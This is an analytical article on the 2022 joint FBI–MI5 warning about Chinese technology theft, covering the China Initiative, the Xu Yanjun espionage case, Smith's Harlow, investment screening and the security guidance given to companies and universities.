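# The Joint Warning on China by the Heads of the FBI and MI5, London, July 2022

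## How the two agencies came to warn about China together

On 6 July 2022 Christopher Wray, director of the FBI, and Ken McCallum, director general of MI5, gave a joint public address about China at Thames House, MI5's London headquarters. They told an audience of business and academic leaders that the Chinese state was taking Western technology by many routes, some of them lawful, and that companies and universities should do more to protect themselves. The heads of the two agencies had never shared a public platform before, according to McCallum's speech (MI5, 2022).

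Intelligence chiefs mostly talk to ministers, but McCallum addressed executives and academics because, in his view, most of what China wanted, by volume, belonged to them and not to the government. Both agencies had been moving towards that view for some years, from different starting points. The FBI had made a long run of arrests, some of which had caused a bitter argument in the United States, while MI5 worked in a country whose governments had been courting Chinese investment not long before.

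### What each agency can do

MI5 is Britain's domestic security service, which counters spying, terrorism and covert interference. The *Security Service Act 1989* gives it two separate functions: protecting national security, and safeguarding the country's economic well-being against threats from people abroad. Under that second function, MI5's work covers private companies' trade secrets, even when no government document is involved. The service works under the Home Secretary, the minister for policing and internal security. For its most intrusive work, such as intercepting calls, it needs a warrant signed by a minister and then approved by an independent judicial commissioner, as MI5 explains in *Law and Governance*. Its officers cannot arrest anyone, so the police make any arrests.

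The FBI is both the US federal police and the domestic counter-intelligence agency, so it can watch a suspected spy, arrest him and pass the evidence to prosecutors at the Justice Department, of which it is part. *FBI Director Christopher Wray's Opening Remarks*, a speech from early 2020, lists criminal charges, civil injunctions, sanctions and visa cancellations among the tools available to the FBI and its partners.

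The two agencies worked together, for example, against Xu Yanjun, an officer of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, who sought aerospace secrets in Europe and America. McCallum said MI5 worked with the people Xu was targeting in Britain to limit the risk until the FBI could deal with the problem for both countries. A US court convicted Xu in late 2021.

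MI5 also had weaker laws to rely on than the FBI. McCallum complained in MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021* (2021) that it was not a crime to be an undeclared foreign intelligence agent in Britain, and that the country still relied on an espionage law from 1911. American prosecutors, by contrast, charged people with acting as illegal agents of the Chinese government. A National Security Bill meant to close the gap was before Parliament when the two men spoke. In the meantime, MI5 could often do little about undeclared agents except warn the people around them.

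### Made in China 2025

Both directors cited Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that the Chinese government published in 2015, as a guide to what Beijing wanted. The plan names ten broad sectors in which China means to become a leading producer. Wray discussed it in a speech on 31 January 2022, which BUILA's *FBI warns of Chinese gov't 'threat' in US* (2022) reported for British university staff who work with foreign students. He mentioned robotics, vehicles and aerospace from the list and said China then used every means it had to steal the technology. McCallum used the plan to show that China's ambition was hardly a secret. He also cited an early remark by Xi Jinping, China's leader, that the country must find "asymmetrical steps" in core technologies where it could not otherwise catch up with the West by 2050.

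Read this way, the plan can help a counter-intelligence officer identify likely targets. If the state has declared that it wants to build something that a Western firm makes better than any Chinese firm can, the Western firm should expect to be a target. Xu's case fits this pattern, because the secrets he sought included those of an advanced engine made by the American manufacturer GE, and Wray said that Chinese state-owned companies were openly trying to copy the engine.

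A list of sectors is evidence of what a government wants, but not of how it will get it. A country can enter a new industry through its own research, or by hiring people, buying licences and buying companies, so the evidence of theft has to come from the cases. The list also does not show who is safe. In his early 2020 speech, Wray described thefts aimed at rice and corn seeds, and at pricing data and internal strategy papers, which no industrial plan would include.

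### The China Initiative and its critics

The American campaign got its name on 1 November 2018, when Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the Justice Department's China Initiative. On the same day, as VOA reported in *Justice Department Ramping Up Fight Against Chinese Espionage* (2018), a grand jury indicted a Chinese state-owned company and a Taiwanese firm in a case concerning the trade secrets of Micron, an American maker of memory chips. Two government reports earlier that year, one on China's trade practices and one on its acquisition of foreign technology, had laid the groundwork for the initiative.

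The initiative was a set of priorities with a working group made up of the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, a senior FBI executive, five US attorneys (the chief federal prosecutors of their districts) and several other officials. It created no new offence or agency. A department fact sheet lists its goals. The first was to find the most important trade-secret cases and make sure investigators had the resources to finish them. Another, which led to most of the later trouble, was to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", the department's term for people such as researchers in laboratories and universities whom China had drawn into passing on technology.

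Wray became the initiative's most prominent public voice. On 7 July 2020 he spoke at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, and promised more detail on China than the FBI had ever given publicly. The institute's transcript, Mead and Wray's *The Threat Posed by the Chinese Government and the Chinese Communist Party* (2020), contains much of what he would tell the London audience two years later: that China used companies and students as well as spies, that its theft amounted to one of the largest transfers of wealth in history, and that the FBI was opening a new China case about every ten hours. He also linked the bulk theft of personal records, including those of some 150 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax, to China's wish to lead in artificial intelligence, since such data could help develop AI tools.

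Wray gave two kinds of examples in that speech. He cited three men from industry who had been convicted over stolen trade secrets, including Hongjin Tan, who took secrets worth more than $1 billion from an Oklahoma petroleum company. He also cited four scientists from universities and medical research, but described no theft charge against any of them. Prosecutors accused two of hiding their part in Chinese recruitment schemes while they held American grants. A third had pleaded guilty to filing a false tax return. The fourth, the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, was accused of lying to federal authorities about his Chinese post and pay. Such concealment may matter a good deal to a funding agency, but it is not economic espionage, which is the theft of trade secrets or technology for a foreign state.

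Critics of the initiative based their argument on this difference. The Wire China cited a count by *MIT Technology Review*, which found that prosecutors had indicted some 20 academics based in the United States but formally accused only one of stealing secrets. Hundreds of professors signed a letter asking the attorney general to end the programme. The department dropped its case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Axios' *DOJ ends China Initiative after racial profiling accusations* (2022) reported that the minor fraud cases brought against Asian scientists often failed. Civil rights groups said that the initiative treated people of Chinese descent as suspects.

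Wray had anticipated that charge. He said at the Hudson Institute, as he had earlier in 2020, that he was talking about the Chinese government and the Communist Party, not Chinese people or Chinese Americans. This did not satisfy the critics, because they objected more to the choice of defendants than to the language of speeches.

He repeated the distinction on 31 January 2022 at the Reagan Library in California, in a speech that was otherwise harsher than the one in 2020. He said the threat had become "more brazen" and more damaging than ever, as the South China Morning Post reported in *Threat to US from China is ‘more damaging’ than ever before*. The Winter Olympics were about to open in Beijing, and Washington was preoccupied with Russian pressure on Ukraine.

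Three weeks later, on 23 February, Matthew Olsen announced the end of the China Initiative. He had led the National Security Division since the previous November. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said he believed that real security concerns had driven the department's work. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that he had found no racial bias in it. But Olsen said that grouping cases under a country's name had fed a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to conduct connected with China. Scientists had also told the department that the grant cases were frightening researchers.

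Olsen's division would now supervise research-security cases closely. It would weigh the evidence of intent, whether the false statement had mattered, the case's connection to national or economic security, and whether a civil or administrative penalty would be enough. A broader strategy covering China, Russia, Iran and North Korea replaced the initiative. Prosecutions for espionage and trade-secret theft continued, and Olsen quoted Wray's "more brazen" line with approval. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Joint FBI-MI5 speech illustrates Britain’s big shift on China*, called replacing the initiative a terrible decision and blamed political correctness.

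When Wray arrived in London, the FBI's assessment of China had not changed, but its best-known programme had ended. Prosecution can only deal with a theft after it has happened, and the academic cases had shown the harm in stretching criminal law to cover conduct short of theft. Asking companies and universities to guard themselves carried less of that risk.

### Britain changes course

Britain had to change its policy more than the United States did. Under David Cameron, prime minister from 2010 to 2016, and his finance minister George Osborne, the government sought Chinese trade and investment in what became known as a "Golden Era" of relations. The Washington Examiner piece argues that the two men put that money ahead of security, that Theresa May was firmer, and that policy changed decisively only when the Trump administration pressed Boris Johnson. The piece is by an American commentator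 and gives Washington a good share of the credit, which is a reason for some caution. British sources support its main point. McCallum described MI5's earlier work on China as "previously-constrained", without saying what had constrained it. A year after the speech, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the agencies, also questioned the wisdom of putting trade with China before security, as Channel 4 News reported in *UK targeted ‘prolifically and aggressively’ by China* (2023).

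The clearest break came in 2020, when Johnson's government decided to remove the equipment of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, from Britain's 5G mobile networks. The Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, gives the end of 2027 as the deadline for removing all of it. Wray had set out the American case against the company at the Hudson Institute, saying that Huawei could collect whatever passed through its equipment and would have to hand it over if the Chinese government asked. This argument does not depend on whether Huawei has ever been caught doing so.

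McCallum took over MI5 in April 2020, and his public language on China became tougher in stages. At his first media briefing, that October, he compared Russia to bad weather and China to climate change, meaning that China was the bigger long-term problem. He also said that Britain needed to work with China on some issues while confronting its covert activity (BBC News, *New MI5 chief says UK facing 'nasty mix' of threats*, 2020).

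McCallum's threat update of 14 July 2021 dealt at length with state threats, the British term for hostile covert activity by foreign governments. He spoke of universities losing their discoveries and of foreign spies making more than 10,000 disguised approaches to people in Britain on professional networking sites, but he did not say how many of the approaches were Chinese. He named Russia, China and Iran only at the end of that part of the speech, explaining that he wanted attention on the response and not on the culprits. A year later, beside Wray, he singled out the Chinese Communist Party as the "most game-changing challenge" that MI5 faced.

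Between those two speeches, Britain gained a new way to stop foreign buyers. BloombergQuint had reported in October 2020, in *MI5 Chief Says U.K. Plans to Do More to Tackle China Threat*, that ministers wanted the power to undo foreign investments, perhaps even after the deal had closed. Parliament gave them that power in the National Security and Investment Act, which came into force on 4 January 2022.

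The Act requires anyone acquiring more than a quarter of the shares or votes of a company in one of 17 sensitive fields, including defence, advanced materials and artificial intelligence, to notify the government and wait for clearance. Without clearance, the deal has no legal force. In other fields notification is voluntary, but ministers can review a deal if they suspect a risk to national security, even after completion. They can then allow the deal, attach conditions, block it or order the buyer to undo it. The Act names no country. McCallum said in London that it drew on long American experience of screening investments and was already producing a steady flow of cases in which important national interests were at stake.

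It could do nothing about routes that don't involve buying a company or its assets. No minister reviews a case in which a researcher takes files home or an engineer answers a flattering message from a fake recruiter. MI5 needed the help of the audience at Thames House to deal with those cases.

### The week of the speech

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was in its fifth month by July 2022, and McCallum opened by saying that Ukraine was at the front of MI5's mind. Wray said that the FBI was just as intent on Russia, but that China remained the biggest long-term threat to the economic and national security of both countries. DW's *FBI, MI5 warn business leaders about Chinese espionage* (2022) described the joint appearance as a signal of unity between London and Washington. But in the same week the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center publicly voiced concern about the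 sale of Britain's largest semiconductor plant to a Chinese-owned buyer. The Washington Examiner took the statement as a rebuke to Johnson.

While the two men spoke, ministers were resigning in large numbers from the government of Johnson, who himself resigned the next day. Stallard (2022) wrote in *China's espionage poses urgent threat to the UK and US*, a piece for the *New Statesman*, that the address would have led the news on any other day. McCallum had asked for a response that brought together the security agencies, economic ministries, industry and universities, and Stallard pointed out that this would first need a functioning government.

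## What the two directors said about how technology is taken

McCallum went through the methods one at a time, usually with a case for each, and left most of the detail on hacking to Wray. Wray also described ways of hiding who controls a company. Outsiders can use court rulings or insolvency notices to check a few of the cases and see how they ended, but the audience had only the two directors' word for the rest.

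### Recruiting the people who know

McCallum's example of covert theft was Xu Yanjun. The US Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes* describes him as the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States to stand trial. *United States v. Xu* (Davis, 2024), the ruling on his appeal, describes in detail how he worked from 2013 to 2018.

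Xu and his colleagues invited aviation specialists from foreign companies to lecture in China, covered their travel and paid them after the talk. He used a false name and posed as a director of a provincial science association. Most of the people he approached had some connection to China. They included staff at Honeywell and Boeing in the United States and Safran in France, and an engineer at Stork Fokker, which the judge said was in Britain.

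Before a visit, Xu met Chinese experts from state aviation companies or a Nanjing university and told them what technology he wanted. They met the visitor, then judged what the information was worth and what to ask for next. An intelligence officer can hardly assess the design of a fan blade himself, so he needs their help. Wray called them "co-optees", people who help in intelligence work but are not Chinese intelligence officers.

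The charges of attempted theft concerned David Zheng, a GE engineer who specialised in composite fan blades. In March 2017 he received an invitation through LinkedIn to lecture at the Nanjing university. He replied that he could not share GE's proprietary information, but before he left he copied five of the company's export-controlled training documents to his own computer without permission. He received $3,500 for the talk and his travel.

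The FBI interviewed Zheng that November, and he agreed to cooperate in return for a promise not to prosecute him. On the bureau's instructions, Zheng told Xu that GE was sending him to Europe. Xu asked him to bring his work computer and copy its files to a portable drive. In April 2018 Xu travelled to Belgium to meet Zheng, and police arrested Xu, who was carrying blank memory cards and $7,000 in envelopes.

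The jury convicted Xu of conspiracy and attempt. Zheng was already working for the FBI when Xu asked for the computer, so the case is strong evidence of what the MSS wanted and how it tried to get it, but much weaker evidence of how much it got. The case also shows how much McCallum's categories overlap, because the trial covered a hacking operation against Safran as well as the LinkedIn approach and the paid lectures.

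Xu received a 20-year sentence in November 2022, and the appeals court upheld it in July 2024. He had served about a third of it when President Biden cut it to time served in November 2024, on condition that he leave the United States and not return (US Department of Justice, *Executive Grant of Clemency*, 2024). His release was part of an exchange with China, which Tucker, Madhani and Lee (2024) reported in *China releases 3 Americans imprisoned for years as US returns 4 people*. The Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal* named Xu among those Biden granted clemency to secure the exchange.

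McCallum's other aviation case has no public record to compare it with. A British expert answered an approach online, went through what looked like a company's recruitment process and travelled twice to China, where his hosts wined and dined him. They then asked him for detailed technical information on military aircraft, and paid for it. Chinese intelligence officers ran the supposed company. McCallum said MI5 "stepped in" at that point, but he did not name the expert or say how much the man had handed over. The account is believable largely because it closely resembles Zheng's case.

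The method is also old. McCallum read out advice from 1990 in which MI5 warned that Chinese officers took their time making "friends" and built up a sense of debt until the target found it hard to refuse a favour. Networking sites let the officers try this on far more people. He also cited a German political scientist and a NATO maritime scientist in Estonia who had passed information to Chinese intelligence, but these cases had little to do with commercial technology.

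### What happened to Smith's Harlow

McCallum said that technology transfer did not always require clandestine methods. He gave the example of Smith's Harlow, a precision engineering firm in Essex, which agreed in 2017 to pass know-how to a Chinese company, Futures Aerospace, in three stages. Futures paid £3 million for the first stage, which covered quality-control procedures and training courses. After Smith's shared more of its intellectual property, Futures dropped the deal, and Smith's went into administration, a British insolvency procedure. Its chairman said that Futures had got what it wanted and had no need for "the shell of Smith's".

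Smith's supplied training courses, so no one had to break in. A spy in the factory would have had to work in secret and might have misunderstood what he copied. A customer who cancels an order can return a machine but keeps the knowledge of how to run a production line. Each stage of a deal like this one therefore leaves the buyer with less reason to pay for the next, while the seller trains a possible competitor.

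McCallum's dates match Companies House records. *Company Overview for SMITH'S (HARLOW) LIMITED (00549932)* shows that the company went into administration on 3 February 2020 and into liquidation a year later, and ceased to exist in July 2024. McCallum did not mention that a separate company, Harlow Engineering Limited, which traded as "Smiths Harlow", went into administration on 2 March 2022, four months before the speech, according to The Gazette's *Appointment of Administrators* (2022). It worked from Barrows Road in Harlow, the same address that The Gazette's *Notices to Creditors* (2021) gives for the older firm.

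Neither set of records includes a reason for the insolvency. The lost know-how may have left the business too weak to recover under new ownership, or the business may have had troubles that Futures did not cause. McCallum told only the seller's side of the story, and he offered no evidence that Futures had planned from the start to walk away or that the Chinese state had directed it.

Both men answered that last doubt in general terms. McCallum said Chinese law forced companies and individuals to cooperate with the Party, and Wray told the audience to think of the MSS and the Chinese military as something like "silent partners" in any Chinese company they dealt with. Such a legal duty explains how the state could get hold of what Futures had learned, but McCallum left open whether it did. The danger to another small manufacturer is much the same either way, since a buyer with purely commercial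 motives could have ruined Smith's just as thoroughly.

### Hidden owners and missing data

Wray was more worried about buyers whose identity the seller never learns. The Irish Times' *US and UK intelligence chiefs call for vigilance on China's industrial spies* reported his claim that Beijing used "elaborate shell games" to disguise its spying and was even taking advantage of SPACs. A SPAC, or special purpose acquisition company, has no business of its own. It sells shares on a stock exchange and uses the money to buy a private firm, which becomes listed without an ordinary share offering. The danger, presumably, is that a start-up's owners think they are selling to an American fund when some of its money comes from the Chinese state. Press reports of the speech contain no example of this, so it's hard to say how common it is.

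He also said that Beijing was restricting access to the data that foreign companies need for due diligence, the checks a firm makes on a partner before signing. That would make several of the other routes harder to spot. A firm like Smith's might no longer be able to find out who owned its customer or whether the customer also supplied the military.

### Universities and artificial intelligence

McCallum described government action on research links but cited no theft. In 2020, the United States stopped issuing new visas in certain fields to researchers from Chinese military universities. Britain had tightened its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which vets foreign students and researchers in sensitive subjects, and more than 50 students with links to the Chinese military had left. Sengupta (2022), in *China poses 'breathtaking' threat to West and bigger danger than Russia*, wrote that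 Britain had forced them out on suspicion of exploiting research, but McCallum said only that MI5 had "seen" them leave. Britain had almost 150,000 Chinese students at the time, and McCallum called their presence good for both sides in almost all cases.

Universities had also signed partnerships voluntarily. Times Higher Education's *Imperial College London to close China-sponsored research centres* cited a 2021 report by the think tank Civitas, which found that 20 British universities had dealings with 29 Chinese universities and nine companies with military links. The article also repeated a report in *The Times* that the tax authority was about to tell up to 200 academics that it was investigating them for possible breaches of export controls. These partnerships are closer to the Smith's Harlow case than to Xu's, because the university agrees to the transfer and often takes money for it.

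Both directors mentioned artificial intelligence as one item in a list. McCallum told his listeners that China was probably interested in their know-how if they worked in "cutting-edge tech, AI, advanced research or product development". Wray said that Chinese spies were after companies working on everything "from aviation, to AI, to pharma", according to Claims Journal's *FBI Chief Says China Trying to ‘Ransack’ Western Businesses*. Neither McCallum's text nor the press coverage of Wray includes a case of stolen AI. A British example involving university research, and a contract rather than theft, emerged two years later. In RUSI's *Chinese firm sought to use UK university links to access AI* (2024), Charles Parton, a China specialist at the institute, criticised a university partnership with Jari, a Chinese company that he said made weapons. He called the partnership "clearly highly inappropriate"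 and complained that those responsible had signed the contract before asking the government for permission.

### Hacking

Wray, the FBI director, said China had a "lavishly resourced" hacking programme, "bigger than that of every other major country combined". He did not say what he was measuring, which could be staff, money, the number of break-ins or the amount of data taken. A country might lead on one of these and not on another. Taken literally, the comparison includes the United States, whose programme is secret. Wray may well have seen figures that support the claim, but nobody outside government can test it.

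The evidence that China hacks on a large scale is much better. In 2021 the United States, Britain and their allies blamed hackers affiliated with the Chinese government for an attack on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system. In January 2022 Wray estimated that this campaign had compromised about 10,000 American companies, according to ClearanceJobs, a site for Americans with security clearances. US prosecutors also charged four Chinese nationals affiliated with the MSS over a long effort to break into the computers of companies, universities and government bodies. McCallum said that Britain had attributed three hacking groups to the MSS and shared intelligence with 37 countries over the past year. He added, without giving details, that his side had disrupted a "sophisticated threat" to aerospace companies in May 2022.

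Some thefts did not involve computers. According to the BBC's *China*, Wray described people linked to Chinese companies digging up genetically modified seeds in rural America. The companies would have needed billions of dollars and nearly a decade to develop the seeds on their own.

### Why interference came into it

Both men also described interference in politics. McCallum recalled MI5's January 2022 alert to Parliament about Christine Lee, who ran a law firm. MI5 said she had built links with current and aspiring MPs on behalf of the Chinese Communist Party. McCallum said she was connected to the United Front Work Department, the party body that cultivates people of influence. Wray described an attempt to stop the campaign of a candidate for Congress in New York, a critic of Beijing who had taken part in the Tiananmen Square protests. He said agents of the Chinese government hired a private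 investigator to find damaging information and, when none turned up, discussed inventing a scandal involving a sex worker or staging a car accident.

Neither case involved technology. McCallum argued that interference made theft easier to get away with, because it led people to accept mass theft as "the cost of doing business these days" and helped the Party to set international standards in its own favour. That is plausible, but he gave no example of a politician or executive who had been persuaded in this way to tolerate theft. The New York case is better evidence of how Beijing treats its critics abroad than of a link between interference and theft.

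### What the case counts measure

McCallum said MI5 was running seven times as many investigations into Chinese activity as in 2018. He gave no starting figure, so the rise could be from 10 cases to 70 or from 100 to 700. He also said MI5 had more than doubled its previously constrained effort against China. If cases grew sevenfold while effort grew two- or threefold, the average investigation must have received less attention than in 2018. Greater effort will also uncover more cases, even if the amount of spying stays the same.

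The FBI's figures are more specific and, by contrast, show a decline. In London, Wray said the bureau opened a Chinese espionage case every 12 hours on average, or about 730 a year. He had said every ten hours in 2020 and again before a Senate committee in April 2021, as Defense One's *FBI Opens a Case on Chinese Activity ‘Every 10 Hours’* reported. That would be about 876 a year, so the rate of new cases had dropped by a sixth. The end of the China Initiative cannot explain the drop, since Wray had already given the 12-hour figure in January 2022, before the programme closed.

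This doesn't mean that China was stealing less, since the bureau may have been busy with existing cases, or Wray may have been rounding. He put the total at over 2,000 in both April 2021 and January 2022, although the FBI would have opened some 600 or 700 new cases in between. Either it was closing old ones about as fast, or "over 2,000" was a loose figure. The total also covered every investigation that led back to the Chinese government, not just those involving technology. For economic espionage, which was only part of the total, Wray claimed a rise of 1,300 per cent over "the last several years", again without giving a starting number.

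An agency opens an investigation when it has a suspicion it thinks worth pursuing. The number of open investigations depends on what China does, how many agents work on China, and what their superiors ask them to look for. It leaves out thefts that no one has noticed. The figures are good evidence that both agencies had made China a priority, but a company can't use them to estimate how likely it is to lose its secrets.

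### The biggest wealth transfer in history

McCallum said, without naming anyone, that people had described China's acquisition of Western know-how as "the biggest wealth transfer in human history". Wray had used a slightly weaker version in 2020. Keith Alexander, then head of the US National Security Agency, had made a similar claim in a 2012 talk at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, when he called the theft of industrial secrets by hackers the greatest transfer of wealth in history. He was not speaking only about Chinese hacking, and he relied partly on estimates from companies that sell security software.

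Xu's sentencing shows how hard it is to estimate the loss from even one theft. Under American sentencing guidelines, his term depended partly on the loss he had intended to cause. Probation officers put it between $65 million and $150 million, starting from GE's estimate that developing an engine cost $107 million. Xu's lawyers said it should be zero because any future harm to GE's market position was guesswork. The trial judge arrived at $50,094,000 by assuming that a Chinese rival would take no more than 1 per cent of GE's business for one year. Assuming five years instead would have made the figure about five times as large.

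In another case, Wray measured the loss by the victim's market value. In January 2022 he said that theft by the Chinese company Sinovel had cut an American firm's value from $1.6 billion to $200 million and its staff from 900 to 300. Market value reflects real damage that an estimate based on research costs would miss, but share prices also move with other news about a company.

Estimating a national total means extending guesses like these to thefts that nobody has detected. The word "transfer" is also slightly misleading, because the owner of a stolen design still has it. The owner may lose future sales, but the thief gains them only by managing to build and sell the product.

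## What companies were told to do

Neither director told companies to leave China. McCallum said he wanted a Britain "both connected and resilient", and that a firm or university could protect itself without becoming a fortress or ending its dealings with China. Wray was warier. He did not want to discourage business with China altogether, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Heads of FBI, MI5 Issue Joint Warning on Chinese Spying*, but he was openly sceptical about Chinese partners.

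McCallum also explained why he was asking companies to do this work themselves. MI5 planned to expand its effort against China further, but an agency big enough to deal with all of the activity would be unaffordable and, in a democracy, "wildly disproportionate". He preferred to make Britain a harder target. That leaves much of the work to the organisations being targeted, and he admitted that no guidance could fit every case.

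### Four questions for the board

McCallum closed with four questions for every company, research institution or new venture. *Secure Innovation* (2023), a booklet for technology start-ups, gives the practical detail. It comes from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), MI5's present advice arm, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ.

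McCallum asked whether the board had a strategy for these risks and discussed it, or whether it was "the subject you never quite get to". In practice, this means making one director responsible for security and weighing it alongside the firm's other risks. Otherwise, the board is likely to consider a Chinese partnership only as a sales proposal.

On security culture, companies were asked whether people at all levels thought about security or left it to a department they called only in an emergency. The booklet recommends training people from their first day and giving them a routine way to report worries without blame. An engineer who receives a flattering invitation to lecture abroad is more likely to mention it if he doesn't expect to get in trouble.

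McCallum also asked whether organisations knew what their "crown jewels" were, the things whose theft would compromise their future. Protecting them means listing them, limiting access to the people who need it, and keeping backups separate from the main system. NPSA and NCSC concede that a small company can't protect everything against every threat, so when a firm makes the list, it also decides what to guard less closely. Files and prototypes are easier to guard than know-how like that sold by Smith's Harlow.

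The last question concerned controls on funding, partnerships and the supply chain. Here the booklet advises firms to decide why they want a partner, check who it is, choose what to share and when, and write protection for their data into the contract. Firms may also need an export licence, even if they send only technical knowledge abroad.

Outside advisers drew up their own checklists based on the speech. The American law firm Foley & Lardner, in *U.S. and British Law Enforcement Agencies Issue Unprecedented Warning About Chinese Espionage*, told businesses to fix known software flaws promptly, hire outsiders to test their defences and consider keeping their most valuable secrets on computers with no internet connection. Most of its list was about hacking and would be sensible for a company with no Chinese connections. Advice on choosing partners is harder to follow, because a company may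 have to give up money.

### The schemes on offer

McCallum referred his audience to the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), then the part of MI5 that gave organisations security advice. He named four of its schemes, including Trusted Research, which helps universities judge the risks of research partnerships; Secure Innovation, which is for young technology companies; and Protected Procurement, which concerns buying from suppliers.

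The fourth, Think Before You Link, dealt with fake profiles on networking sites. On 17 May 2022, CPNI had released an app for it that helps users judge whether a profile is genuine and report it if they have doubts. The same day, the University of Portsmouth released a survey of 1,000 professionals who used LinkedIn or Facebook for work, according to the UK government's *New app to counter malicious approaches online*. Three-quarters said they had knowingly received requests from suspicious profiles, but 53 per cent could not name a state that posts such profiles.

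By the day of the speech, seven weeks after the free app's launch, users' reports had given MI5 more than 100 new intelligence leads. A lead may prove useless, and the figure does not measure how many users avoided a spy.

### Wray's long view

Business Standard reported that Wray encouraged executives to work with the FBI and MI5 so that they would have better intelligence when deciding whether a Chinese partnership was worth the risk. He also asked them to "take the long view", according to South China Morning Post's *Directors of FBI and Britain’s MI5 raise fresh alarms about Chinese spying*. He argued that keeping a technical lead may add more to a company's value than selling into the huge Chinese market through a partner, only to have the partner and the Chinese government copy the product.

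Once a Chinese partner has copied the product, the foreign firm may lose its sales in China and face a new competitor elsewhere. But the sales appear in this year's accounts, while the loss is uncertain and may fall on later management, so an executive can benefit personally from a deal that harms the company. Wray's reasoning is strongest for a firm with a secret that will stay valuable for years. If the product will be obsolete in two years, or Chinese rivals can already make it, accepting the deal may be the better choice.

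He also warned about Taiwan, where the danger extends even to firms with no secrets. He said a forcible Chinese takeover of the island would be "one of the most horrific business disruptions the world has ever seen". Investments built up over years "could become hostages", as they had in Russia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. and U.K. leaders raise fresh alarms about Chinese espionage*. He said many Western companies were still doing business in Russia when ties were suddenly cut, and that similar sanctions on China would do far more damage.

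Wray added that China was looking for ways to protect its economy from sanctions, and called this "a clue". A report in the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, objected that he had not explained how the FBI connected those efforts with any plan to invade Taiwan. China may have had other reasons. Some cybersecurity experts had been calling for sanctions on China over hacking for more than a year, and any government at odds with Washington could learn from what had happened to Russia. A week earlier, Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, had seen no indication that Xi was about to take Taiwan by force, although he seemed to be preparing for the possibility. Wray told reporters afterwards that he didn't know whether the war in Ukraine had made an invasion more likely.

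A company can take the warning seriously without accepting the clue, because it only needs to believe that war or sanctions are possible. But it doesn't know how likely they are. Suppose a factory in China takes five years to pay for itself. If the chance of a rupture is 1 per cent a year, the owner has about a 5 per cent chance of losing the factory before then. At 10 per cent a year, the chance is about 41 per cent. A sensible board would make opposite decisions in these two cases, and Wray's remarks on Taiwan gave it little help in judging which was more likely.

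### An invented example

A hypothetical British start-up has 12 staff, enough cash for five months, and an AI model that finds flaws in metal parts from X-ray images. A fund that gets most of its money from a Chinese manufacturer offers £3 million for a fifth of the start-up's shares.

The strategy question makes the founders decide what they would refuse before they start negotiating, and consider later customers. NPSA and NCSC warn that an early choice of partner can affect who will do business with a company afterwards. Their booklet says Smith's Harlow lost its licence to make military equipment for Western powers because of its links with the Chinese investor, a detail McCallum left out. If the founders hope to sell to defence firms, £3 million may be too low a price.

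Their crown jewels are the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, which determine what it can do), the labelled X-rays, and what two engineers know about the training methods that failed. Someone could copy the weights in minutes and leave the originals in place. So the founders keep the model on their own machines, and the fund tests it by sending in its own X-rays and getting results back. The founders also write limits on technical information into the contract and tell the engineers which questions they may decline to answer. These steps cost little, and the advice is most useful here.

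The guidance helps much less with the decision itself. The stake is below the 25% threshold for compulsory notification under the National Security and Investment Act, so the founders may have no ministerial ruling to rely on. They can check who owns the fund, but Wray said that Beijing was restricting the data needed for such checks. Even a clean record would not prove that the manufacturer will keep what it learns to itself. A contract is only a partial safeguard. *Secure Innovation*, the version of the guidance that ODNI published for the American intelligence community, acknowledges that legal protection for intellectual property in general is only partial.

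If the founders refuse the money and find no other investor, the company closes but its secrets stay safe. The country may benefit, but the founders and staff bear the loss, and McCallum offered nothing to make up for it. A board could answer all four of his questions well and still be evenly divided on whether to take the money.

### From CPNI to the Five Eyes principles

McCallum said in London that CPNI wanted to reach ten times as many organisations and would probably need a new name. On 13 March 2023 the government replaced it with NPSA. The Home Office's *National Protective Security Authority begins work* (2023) says NPSA took over CPNI's responsibilities with a broader remit, because the threats now extended far beyond critical infrastructure. NPSA would advise start-ups, universities and other organisations with little or no security expertise.

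In October 2023, Wray and McCallum appeared together again in Palo Alto, California, with their counterparts from Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The five countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, and the heads of their domestic security agencies had never appeared in public together. Their panel at Stanford University's Hoover Institution drew more than 450 people, according to The Stanford Daily's *Unprecedented response to unprecedented threat* (2023).

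The agencies used the summit to launch five principles for technology companies, which were advised to know the threats and to secure their environment, products, partnerships and growth. On stage, McCallum suggested that people read the principles on the website. *Five Principles to Secure Innovation*, as published by New Zealand's security service (NZSIS), overlaps with much of McCallum's four questions. It recommends a security lead on the board, a list of critical assets and background checks on partners. It goes further than the questions by recommending that products be secure from the start and by covering export controls, travel and the screening of new staff as companies grow.

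Artificial intelligence got much more attention in Palo Alto than it had in London. In the Hoover Institution's transcript (2023), Wray says China was keenly interested in stealing American AI because the United States led the field. He also feared that China would use AI to exploit the personal and corporate data it had already stolen, making its hacking more effective. The Record's *Five Eyes intelligence chiefs warn of ‘sharp rise’ in commercial espionage* (2023) quotes McCallum as saying that states which led in AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology would "have the power to shape all our futures".

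Much of this technology comes from very small companies. Wray said that as a start-up grows from "four guys in a garage" into a thriving business, its work becomes interesting to China before the company has learned to protect it. But McCallum said it would be "a false victory" to make the average start-up as hard a target as MI5 ought to be.

All five countries had their own versions of the full Secure Innovation guidance by October 2024. The agencies have since added advice on particular risks. In September 2025, for example, CSIS's *Canadian and U.S. intelligence partners issue guidance to protect Western tech startups* (2025) warned that foreign entities could acquire technology and skills by exploiting international pitch competitions, where founders present their ideas to seek funding.

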